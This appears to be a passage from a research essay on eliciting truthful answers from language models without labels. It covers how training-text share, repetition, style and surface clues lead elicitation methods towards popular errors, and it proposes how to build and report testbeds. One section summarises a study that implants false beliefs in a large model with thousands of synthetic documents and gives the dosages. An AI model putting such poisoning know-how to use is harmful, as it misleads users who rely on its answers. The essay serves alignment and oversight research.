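People who misremember the year of an obscure treaty give many different wrong years, but most people who are wrong about how much of the brain we use say 10%. A popular misconception is therefore more like Krestnikov's consistent rule than the random slips. This suggests that the balance of text matters more for misconceptions than for ordinary mistakes, because people repeat the same wrong answer, which can then appear more often than the correct one.

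A model that gives only its most likely answer also does better when errors are scattered than when they agree. It will answer correctly if the correct answer has 40% of the probability and six wrong answers have 10% each, but not if one wrong answer has the whole 60%. In Krestnikov's experiments, 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%.

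The comparison is limited because each false rule produced wrong answers to a large set of problems, whereas a misconception is usually one false claim surrounded by mostly accurate text. The exception in the table's last row may be closer to a misconception. Its wrong solutions added the same number to the first product and were otherwise correct. The correct solutions got 55.6% of the probability, although the error was perfectly consistent. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

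A misconception may also conflict with other things the model has learned. If people used only 10% of their brains, most brain injuries would be harmless, but plenty of medical text describes the opposite. When one of Krestnikov's variations added checks that linked the false rule to other kinds of maths, the correct solution scored higher in 60% to 71% of comparisons, up from about half. This result fits the idea that a false belief is harder to learn when other facts contradict it, though it comes only from the less reliable one-to-one measure.

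All these models were far smaller than current ones, which may be better at detecting such conflicts. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

### Formal text can count for more

A document count gives a newspaper article and a social media post the same weight, but a model may learn more from one than the other. In an early test, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and two conflicting sets of facts about each. For each person, five biographies in one style gave the first set of facts, and five in another style gave the second. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these biographies, then checked which version of each fact was more probable under the model.

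| Styles compared | How often the first style's facts were more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

Mass splitting can't explain these differences, because each side had only one answer. A match in style between the test sentences and the newspapers can't explain them alone either, because the newspaper version still won 64.8% of the time when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel. But the newspaper version beat the novel version much more often for birth dates (80.1%) than for employers (55.0%).

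Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers. For some people, most of the other biographies agreed with the one from a newspaper in the first group. For other people, there was only one biography from each group, so neither version had more support. The model favoured the first group for these people too, apparently because it had learned that those newspapers were usually in the majority. In a similar experiment, they made the novels agree with nine times as many other biographies as the newspapers did, which reversed the model's preference for newspapers.

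Expert text might benefit from this effect, since textbooks and medical sites agree with much other writing. But the model in this experiment gave weight to sources for agreeing with the majority, not for being accurate, so a source that often contradicted popular errors could lose influence if those errors dominated the corpus. The experiment also relied on invented biographies and further training of one older model, with briefer checks on others, so it doesn't show how much style matters in ordinary training.

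### False statements in the same document

A model can also use nearby statements as clues to whether a document is reliable. The underlying assumption is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*.

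Suppose half the documents on a question come from careless writers, who assert the lay view 70% of the time, and half from careful writers, who assert it 10% of the time. The lay view's text share is then 40%. Suppose also that 20% of careless writers' other statements are false, compared with 5% of careful writers'. After one false statement, the odds that the writer is careless are 4 to 1, so the chance that the lay view comes next is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10%, or 58%. After one true statement, it is about 37%. A single false statement therefore makes the lay view the more likely one, even though its text share is still 40%.

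Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events for factuality. About 2.1% of the events were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if false events were spread at random. The proportion of false events also varied 23% more between articles than expected by chance.

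These figures support the hypothesis less strongly than they appear to. The labels seem to record whether an event happened according to the article. If so, an event marked false is one the article denies, as in "the minister did not resign", and the article could be entirely accurate. The clustering may show only that some articles contain more denials than others.

The experiments with models are more convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small model on pairs of invented facts that were either both correct or both random. If a fraction ρ of the pairs is correct, a model that can tell which kind it is reading saves up to

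−ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the second fact. The saving is 1 bit if half the pairs are correct and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even with 99% correct, the model eventually learned to distinguish the two kinds. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training text, but its internal activations did not separate true from false until about batch 7,500.

They also had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model complete statements about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true statements as after two false ones. A completion rate therefore depends on the accuracy of the text in the prompt as well as its style.

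In the small model's training text, the "true" answer was the most frequent one. If a misconception dominated a corpus, the same process could lead a model to treat text that repeats the misconception as reliable and text that corrects it as mistaken.

### How many documents implant a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how much text it takes to change a large model's correct answers. They had another model write documents supporting a false claim, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

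The model usually began to give the false answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, it gave false answers at a high rate on the more plausible claims. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, required more documents. Across 24 claims, the probability the model initially gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of success. The same amount of text can therefore have very different effects on different questions.

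The documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and agreed with a single detailed account. Making them more realistic mattered much less. This fits Krestnikov's finding that models easily learn consistent errors.

Naming well-known people and institutions in the documents made almost no difference compared with naming invented ones or none at all. Li, Cao and colleagues did find an advantage for formal text, but their model was trained on two conflicting versions together, while all the documents about a claim in this experiment supported the same version. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the false belief on some tests, so style may have mattered more than names.

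These counts don't translate into shares of the training text. Dolma contains about 46,000 documents supporting a link between vaccines and autism, well above 10,000, but more than twice as many opposing it, and all of them are scattered among billions of others. The false documents in this experiment came in a concentrated block at the end of training, and only what the model had already learned contradicted them.

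Even a successfully implanted claim did not always determine the model's answer. A model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to find mistakes in a passage that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

### Sources and repetition in a prompt

Repetition has a strong effect within a single prompt, though this differs from learning during training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. Each table named an invented source. The models generally favoured tables from government agencies over those from newspapers, and tables from newspapers over those from individuals and social media users.

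The researchers then set one government table against social media sources that agreed with one another:

| Social media evidence | Average shift towards social media |
|---|---|
| One table, naming two users as sources | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points |

In both conditions with a repeated table, all the models ended up favouring social media. A second copy from the same user had almost as much effect as one from a different user, so most of the effect came from repetition rather than extra support. The experiment didn't change the training text, so it doesn't show whether duplicate pages in a training corpus have the same effect.

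Other studies suggest that the strength of such effects depends on the rest of the prompt and on what the model has learned. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repeated evidence had less influence when the prompt already contained balanced evidence for both sides. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a user and another source endorsed different wrong answers. Models that changed their answers tended to give the one endorsed by whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted known facts, for example by naming London as the capital of Poland. Models were more likely to give the memorised answer when the topic was common in training text, but the effect varied between models and with the wording of the question.

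Since repetition alone can change an answer, a tester should mention each view equally often in the prompt.

### Errors when the right answer was in the text

A model can also give an answer that has little support in its training text. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) traced models' false statements to training corpora. In one test, they asked models whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The correct answer was always no, but models often named a senator. For the Llama models, the corpus commonly included a Wikipedia article that gave that senator's real college.

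Other errors did have a source in the text. When the models wrote programs that relied on non-existent software packages, between 38% and 72% of the invented names appeared in the corpora. Many of these names were correct in their original context, for example as the name of a file in someone's own project. But when models described meetings between historical figures who were never alive at the same time, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not learned these stories from the text.

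The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and only the OLMo model's training data was public. For the Llama and GPT models, Ravichander and colleagues used C4 and OpenWebText as proxies. They also recorded only whether an answer was present, not whether it was more common than competing answers. The senator test therefore shows that having the correct fact in the text is not enough for a model to answer correctly, but it doesn't show that the model chose a less common answer over a more common one.

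High frequency doesn't guarantee that a model will retain a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models learned and lost during intervals of training. Models lost about 5% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval, and learned about 8% of those that appeared only one to ten times.

### What a text share can predict

A useful way to combine these findings is to start with the odds given by the text share and adjust them for everything else. If the lay view has 70% of the text, its odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. An influence that favours the expert view divides these odds by some factor. In Krestnikov's experiment with random slips, the correct answer's share of 59.0% corresponds to a factor of 0.59/0.41, or about 1.44. The table also shows an invented factor of 4, to represent a model that has strong independent reasons to reject the lay view:

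| Lay view's text share | Lay share of answers, factor of 1.44 | Lay share of answers, factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 46% | 23% |
| 70% | 62% | 37% |
| 90% | 86% | 69% |

A small text gap is therefore a poor guide to a model's answer, and a large gap is a more dependable one. For a popular misconception, the factor could be close to 1, as it was for most of the consistent false rules. It could be much larger if the model can work out the answer from other knowledge or if post-training favours expert sources, and below 1 if the prompt resembles unreliable text. No experiment has yet measured the factor for real misconceptions in a large model.

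Text share should work best for predicting a base model's answers, averaged over many kinds of prompt, to questions where one wrong answer is common and little else in the corpus contradicts it. It is much less suited to predicting the exact percentage of lay answers or what a post-trained model will say.

The same uncertainty makes it risky to infer the share of each view in the training text from a model's answers. If a model gives the lay answer 37% of the time, the lay view's share of the text would be 70% with a factor of 4, but 37% with a factor of 1.

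## Which gap a test of label-free elicitation needs

A tester choosing questions for label-free elicitation can look for errors that are common among people, common in text or prominent inside the model. These often go together, but not always. For example, most people may believe that we use only 10% of our brains, while most text on the subject calls this a myth. There is a reasonable case for each approach.

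### The case for a text gap

The argument has four steps:

1. A label-free method starts with only a set of questions and a model. It doesn't use a survey or any lay person's answers.
2. If something pulls the method towards the lay view, it must therefore be in the model or in the wording of the questions.
3. A model's information about a question comes from its training text.
4. A belief that most people hold but rarely write down has little presence in that text, so it can't do much to mislead the method.

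If this is right, a survey gap alone doesn't make a question hard for a label-free method.

Theoretical work supports the second step. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) shows that internal coherence maximization and several related methods, which can make models more accurate without outside labels, all look for roughly the set of answers with the highest joint probability according to the pretrained model. Whatever guides these methods towards good answers is therefore already in the model. The paper also proves that, within a broad class of scoring rules, scoring answers by this joint probability gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy, provided the model is the closest available approximation to the process that generates the correct answers. But a model trained to predict text approximates what people write, so the proof gives little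 assurance of accuracy where people mostly write something false.

The third step is less certain. A model can produce an error that hardly anyone has written, because the error fits with other things the model has learned. People may believe the same error for similar reasons. A survey gap would then be a useful warning even without a text gap.

Text that rejects a belief often also reports that the belief is popular. If every article on the subject began "Most people think sugar makes children hyperactive" and then denied it, the lay view's text share would be zero, yet a model could still learn what most people believe. A label-free method might then pick up popularity instead of truth. So the argument shows only that the source of the error must be in the model or the wording. A text share is useful but inconclusive evidence about what is in the model.

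### The case for a survey gap

The test is meant to imitate supervisors who share a mistake that none of them can correct. A tester needs a survey to establish whether people share a mistake.

Researchers also need a survey gap for a fair comparison with ordinary training. The usual alternative to a label-free method is to train the model on lay people's labels. In the blog-author task of Wen and colleagues, for example, the five annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test questions and 54% of the time on the 48 training examples. This is poor accuracy, but it is different from a shared false belief. If the annotators' errors were independent, the researchers could have improved the labels by hiring more people and taking a majority vote. For a misconception that 70% of the public holds, a vote makes the labels worse:

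| People voting on each question | Majority correct if each person is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each person is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 68% | 16% |
| 25 | 85% | 2% |

Real annotators probably rely on some of the same stereotypes about men's and women's writing, so voting would help less than it does in the middle column. Still, only the last column shows a problem that more human effort can't solve.

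A mistake is also harder to notice when the supervisors share it. If a method marks a claim as true because it is common in text, but most people know it is false, the supervisors will probably catch the error. They are less likely to catch it if they believe the claim too. Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods could fail silently, because people will want to use them where no correct labels exist to check the results.

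The weakness of this case is that a survey gap guarantees that lay labels will fail, but not that the label-free method will have any difficulty. Suppose the public is wrong on 100 questions, and the training text favours the expert view on 80 of them and the lay view on 20. A method that merely follows the majority of the text will score 80%, while a model that learns to repeat lay labels will score close to zero. The method fails on all 20 questions where the text favours the lay view, but a tester who had only the survey results couldn't discover this and might take the score for an impressive recovery of knowledge that the supervisors lacked.

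### The case for measuring salience

A third view is that what people believe and what they write matter only through their effects on the model, so testers should measure those effects directly. One reason is that label-free methods score a whole set of answers together, so text shares measured question by question don't determine which set they select.

Suppose a model's text on 20 health questions comes from two kinds of writer, lay writers and specialists. Internal coherence maximization scores each label by its log-probability given the other 19. If those 19 all express the lay view, the model can infer that it is reading a lay writer and predict the last label accordingly. Here are two invented cases:

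| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text by lay writers | 70% | 30% |
| How often lay writers assert the lay view | 90% | 95% |
| How often specialists assert the expert view | 95% | 80% |
| Lay view's text share on each question | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| Score if all 20 labels follow the lay view | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Score if all 20 labels follow the expert view | −1.0 | −4.5 |

Higher scores are better, so the method chooses the expert view in the first case and the lay view in the second. In both cases, it goes against the majority of the text on every question. The model infers the kind of writer from the other labels, so the amount of text by each kind has little effect on the score. The score depends mainly on how reliably writers of each kind agree among themselves.

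A real model would only approximate this reasoning, and people who hold one popular belief don't usually hold them all. Someone who thinks sugar makes children hyperactive may know that we use all of our brains. Specialists probably reject myths more uniformly than lay people accept them, which would help the expert view. But the expert view could lose this advantage if experts hedge or disagree, even when they write most of the text.

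### Looking for popularity in the activations

One way to measure salience is to compare false statements that differ in popularity. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did something similar with historical beliefs in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then rescaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They applied it to false statements that people once believed, such as the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. For comparison, they wrote other false statements on the same topics, which people of the time would also have rejected. A probe that responded only to truth should score both groups about equally. A tester could repeat this with falsehoods that are popular and unpopular today.

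They set out to test whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that person's beliefs as true. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model to play such figures, and it stayed in character in 98% of its answers about who it was. The training raised the probe's average score for the beliefs of the figure's era by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both then and now.

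Since the training added so little, the once-popular falsehoods probably scored well above zero before it. The model may represent widely held beliefs as partly true. But the probe may also be less certain about obscure historical claims than about the simple statements it learned from, so the scores are only weak evidence that popularity affects them.

Salience is also hard to measure. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may detect how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, instead of what the model represents as true. This matters because in a list of simple facts, the true statements are also the ones most people believe, so a probe trained on that list could learn either property. The tester has to train and check probes on questions where the true answer isn't the most popular one.

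A method may also fail for reasons unrelated to popularity. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that correct labels may not match what a model has learned, and that the model may never have encountered a particular fact. If a method returns the lay answer to a question about such a fact, it could not have found the expert answer, because the model never learned it.

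Finally, a tester can read activations only if the developer releases the model's weights. It is also circular to select questions because a label-free method picks the popular answer, since this selects the method's failures. It is safer to choose questions using surveys and measurements of text, then use salience to check whether they present the intended difficulty.

### What existing methods pick up

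In early work, Burns and colleagues reported that contrast-consistent search often worked well with very little data, and that simpler ways of grouping activations were also highly accurate. They suggested that truth might be a salient feature in a model, and so easy to find. This was a reasonable inference for their datasets, but those datasets were not designed to include a popular error that competes with the truth.

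Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added competing features to the prompts. Besides the test with Alice's opinions, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. The methods had been good at separating positive reviews from negative ones, but with the extra words they did no better than chance. Two simple methods that look for the main differences among activations separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many of the contrast-consistent probes did too, some with 100% accuracy, depending on the random values their training started from.

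No real dataset would contain such an odd feature, so the researchers also tried a subtler one. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering some examples. According to the prompt, she always got texts about companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. Her other answers were correct. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final text, but when that text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The simpler methods mostly remained accurate.

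Their test on TruthfulQA is closest to the problem of popular errors. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, and sometimes began the prompt by describing a professor who answers carefully and doesn't fall for common myths. This improved accuracy, especially for the simpler methods. Giving the same instructions without mentioning a professor also helped. The differences were less consistent in other models. The questions and the model's training text were the same for every prompt, so the share of that text expressing popular or expert views could not have predicted the change in Chinchilla's results.

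In these 2023 experiments, most of the competing features were in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues expected the problem to extend to beliefs learned in training. They argued that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. That is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

Canavan and colleagues came closer in February 2026 with a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for whether it was factually correct and another for its political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model about each property in turn. When the prompt asked whether the statement was left-wing, every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. When it asked whether the statement was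 factually correct, the same was true of every method except a group that combined many probes, and those methods made the equivalent mistake on another dataset.

This is the best available evidence that something a model learned in training can lead label-free methods away from the truth, even when the model is prompted for the truth. However, a statement's political leaning is different from its popularity, and none of the paper's datasets tests "human beliefs", which the paper lists as a concern.

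The same paper shows that some features distract much more than others. The researchers gave the model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and altered the prompt or one of the solutions at random:

| Added feature | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer that agrees with one of the solutions | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation in one solution | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
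| One solution in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

The professor probably had the largest effect because an expert's endorsement is normally a good reason to believe an answer. Popularity may have a similar effect, because most popular beliefs about everyday matters are true and a model could learn to associate popularity with truth.

Wen and colleagues' test of internal coherence maximization on pairs of poems shows the opposite situation. The method did no better than guessing. Exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, so the word was as easy to see as "Banana" or "Shed", but they asked the model only which poem was better.

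The contrast may arise because the simple methods pick out whatever varies most in the activations, while internal coherence maximization relies on what the model has learned about the concept in the prompt, and a poem doesn't have to mention the sun to be good. The salience of a feature therefore depends on the prompt and the method as well as the model. The poems give no reason to expect that internal coherence maximization will be unaffected by popularity, because popular belief is much more closely related to "true" than the sun is to "better".

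### Clues in the wording

The argument for a text gap did not rule out that the wording of the questions could also cause errors. Wording can also lead a method to the right answers for the wrong reason, which makes a testbed look easier than it is.

*Judging by the Cover* measured this in a newer version of TruthfulQA with 790 questions, each paired with one true and one false answer. A simple classifier received six features of each answer, such as its length and its counts of hedging and negating words. It did not receive the question, and none of the features directly showed whether the answer was true. It still classified 68.9% of the answers correctly. Without the count of negating words, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Contrast-consistent search had scored 63.0% on an older version of the benchmark.

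The classifier was trained on correct labels, so it was not label-free, and the two scores come from different formats. But the result shows how much accuracy a method can get by detecting denials. HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and invented answers, has a similar problem to TruthfulQA. Its invented answers averaged 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3.

The researchers then wrote 131 new pairs of answers about misconceptions with the clues reversed. The true answers were short and direct, and the false ones were longer, hedged and full of negations. The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong. The researchers also trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using answers from TruthfulQA. The classifier for a small Llama model was right on 26.7% of the reversed pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

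They also produced a cleaned set of 476 TruthfulQA pairs by removing those that most reinforced the clues. On this set, the six features gave only 52.2% accuracy. Training on it raised the Llama classifier's score on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, and five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. So a label-based classifier that seems to have learned truth from TruthfulQA may partly have learned to recognise denials. The researchers caution that the cleaned set may still contain other clues.

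This problem is hard to avoid with popular misconceptions. Lay people often believe that something happens and experts believe that it doesn't, so the true answer naturally contains a negation. A tester can break the pattern by rewording some of the claims. For example, "children are equally active with and without sugar" states the true claim without a negating word, and "children don't stay calm after eating sugar" states the false claim with one.

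### Four kinds of question

The majority of the public can be right or wrong about a question, and so can the majority of the training text. This gives four combinations, each with a candidate question and a predicted outcome:

| | Most of the public is right | Most of the public is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the text is right | Do vaccines cause autism? Prediction: training on lay labels and label-free methods both succeed. | Do we use only 10% of our brains? Prediction: training on lay labels fails, and label-free methods succeed. |
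| Most of the text is wrong | Does fluoridated water cause cancer? Prediction: training on lay labels succeeds, and label-free methods fail. | Does sugar make children hyperactive? Prediction: both fail. |

Only the entries on vaccines and fluoridated water have measured text shares, the Dolma figures of 31% and 61% support from *Diagnosing our datasets*. The 61% figure is imprecise enough that the true split could be close to even. The text majorities for the other two questions are guesses, as are all four public majorities. Sugar plausibly belongs in the bottom right because parents who write about a "sugar rush" take the effect for granted, and researchers who have found no such effect probably write much less about it. The predicted outcomes also assume that the most salient answer in the model is the one supported by the most text, which may be wrong for the reasons above.

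With enough questions of each kind, a tester can work out what a method follows:

| The method follows | Both right | Only the public right | Only the text right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Public opinion | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| The majority of the text | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |

A method that answers "no" to everything would also get all four example questions right, so each group needs some questions whose true answer is "yes". Each group also needs to be large, because real methods will show mixed patterns that can't be detected reliably with few questions. The margin of error on a method's accuracy can be as large as 20 percentage points with 25 questions in a group, but is at most about 10 with 100.

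Leaving out questions on which the public is right can invalidate the test. Researchers usually score a contrast-consistent probe twice, taking each end of its scale as "true" in turn, and keep the better result. If the public is wrong about every question, truth and popularity are exact opposites, so a probe that detects only popularity will score 0% one way and 100% the other, and the researchers will report a perfect score. If the public is right about half the questions, the same probe scores 50% both ways. The political statements in Canavan and colleagues' study don't have this problem, because a statement's leaning doesn't help to predict whether it is correct.

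A tester can also use the questions in the top left to decide which end means "true" before looking at the rest. Supervisors would have reliable labels for these questions even in real use.

The bottom right corner is closest to the situation that worries researchers, because neither the supervisors nor the bulk of the text would correct the error. The top right corner can show that a method does better than lay labels, but success there is weak evidence that the method finds what is true rather than what is common in the text. If a method fails in the bottom left corner, the text may have misled it, but beliefs shared by the public can't be the explanation.

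### Truths that nobody has written down

All three ways of choosing questions face the objection that the training text contains the expert view on a misconception but not a truth beyond human knowledge. If 2,000 documents discuss a question and only 5% give the expert view, 100 documents still contain the right answer. Questions on which expert text dominates are especially easy cases, but even those in the bottom row of the table differ from questions whose answers nobody has discovered.

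One response is to use questions that records can settle without an expert, as in the blog-author task. The bloggers reported their own gender, and there is probably little or no text discussing who wrote a particular pair of posts, yet the model was right about 80% of the time. To include a popular error, a tester could keep only the pairs for which most annotators chose the wrong author, perhaps because a man had written about a subject they associated with women. These questions would have a survey gap but no meaningful text share, so any pull towards the wrong answer would come from general stereotypes in the text. The tester would still need to check that the training corpus did not include the blogs with their authors' details.

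Researchers could also train a model only on text from before a discovery. In text from the middle of the nineteenth century, both physicists and the public would have accepted the aether, and researchers could score the model's answers against what physicists learned later. This would more closely imitate a truth beyond human knowledge. But old text is scarce, and the resulting model might be too weak to work out the right answer, in which case a failure would be weak evidence against the elicitation method.

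Misconceptions may be harder than the real problem in one respect. When nobody knows the answer to a question, there may be no popular answer to compete with the truth. But other features could compete with it instead, such as which answer people would find most convincing. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many kinds of agent, and those beliefs could be just as consistent as the truth.

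A good result on misconceptions can therefore rule out only one specific failure, and only if the questions were capable of causing it.

### What to report for each question

For other researchers to judge whether a question is hard, and in what way, a testbed should give the following information:

- The exact wording of the question and its answers, with the source and date of the expert view.
- The share of the public that gives each answer or says "don't know", who took part in the survey and when. The survey should use the same wording as the test. If there is a survey of experts, the testbed should include that too.
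- The text share of the lay view, with the corpus, the unit, the number of documents that took a side and the margin of error. If the corpus is a proxy, or if nobody has measured the text share, the testbed should say so.
- The number of documents that give the expert view. A 5% share could mean two documents or 2,000.
- How often the model gives the lay answer before the tester runs any elicitation method, for several prompts.
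- Whether the model can reach the expert answer after training on correct labels for other questions. If it can't, the question doesn't show whether popularity was the obstacle.
- The length of each answer and its use of negation and hedging, together with how well such features predict the correct answers across the whole testbed.
- Whether the question appears in the training corpus with its answer.
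- How the tester found the question, and whether any model's mistakes influenced the choice.

Results should be reported separately for each of the four combinations of public and text majority, with a fifth group for questions whose text share is unknown. Farquhar and colleagues' results also suggest reporting each prompt and each random starting point separately, because an average can hide that half the probes found the truth and half found someone's opinion.
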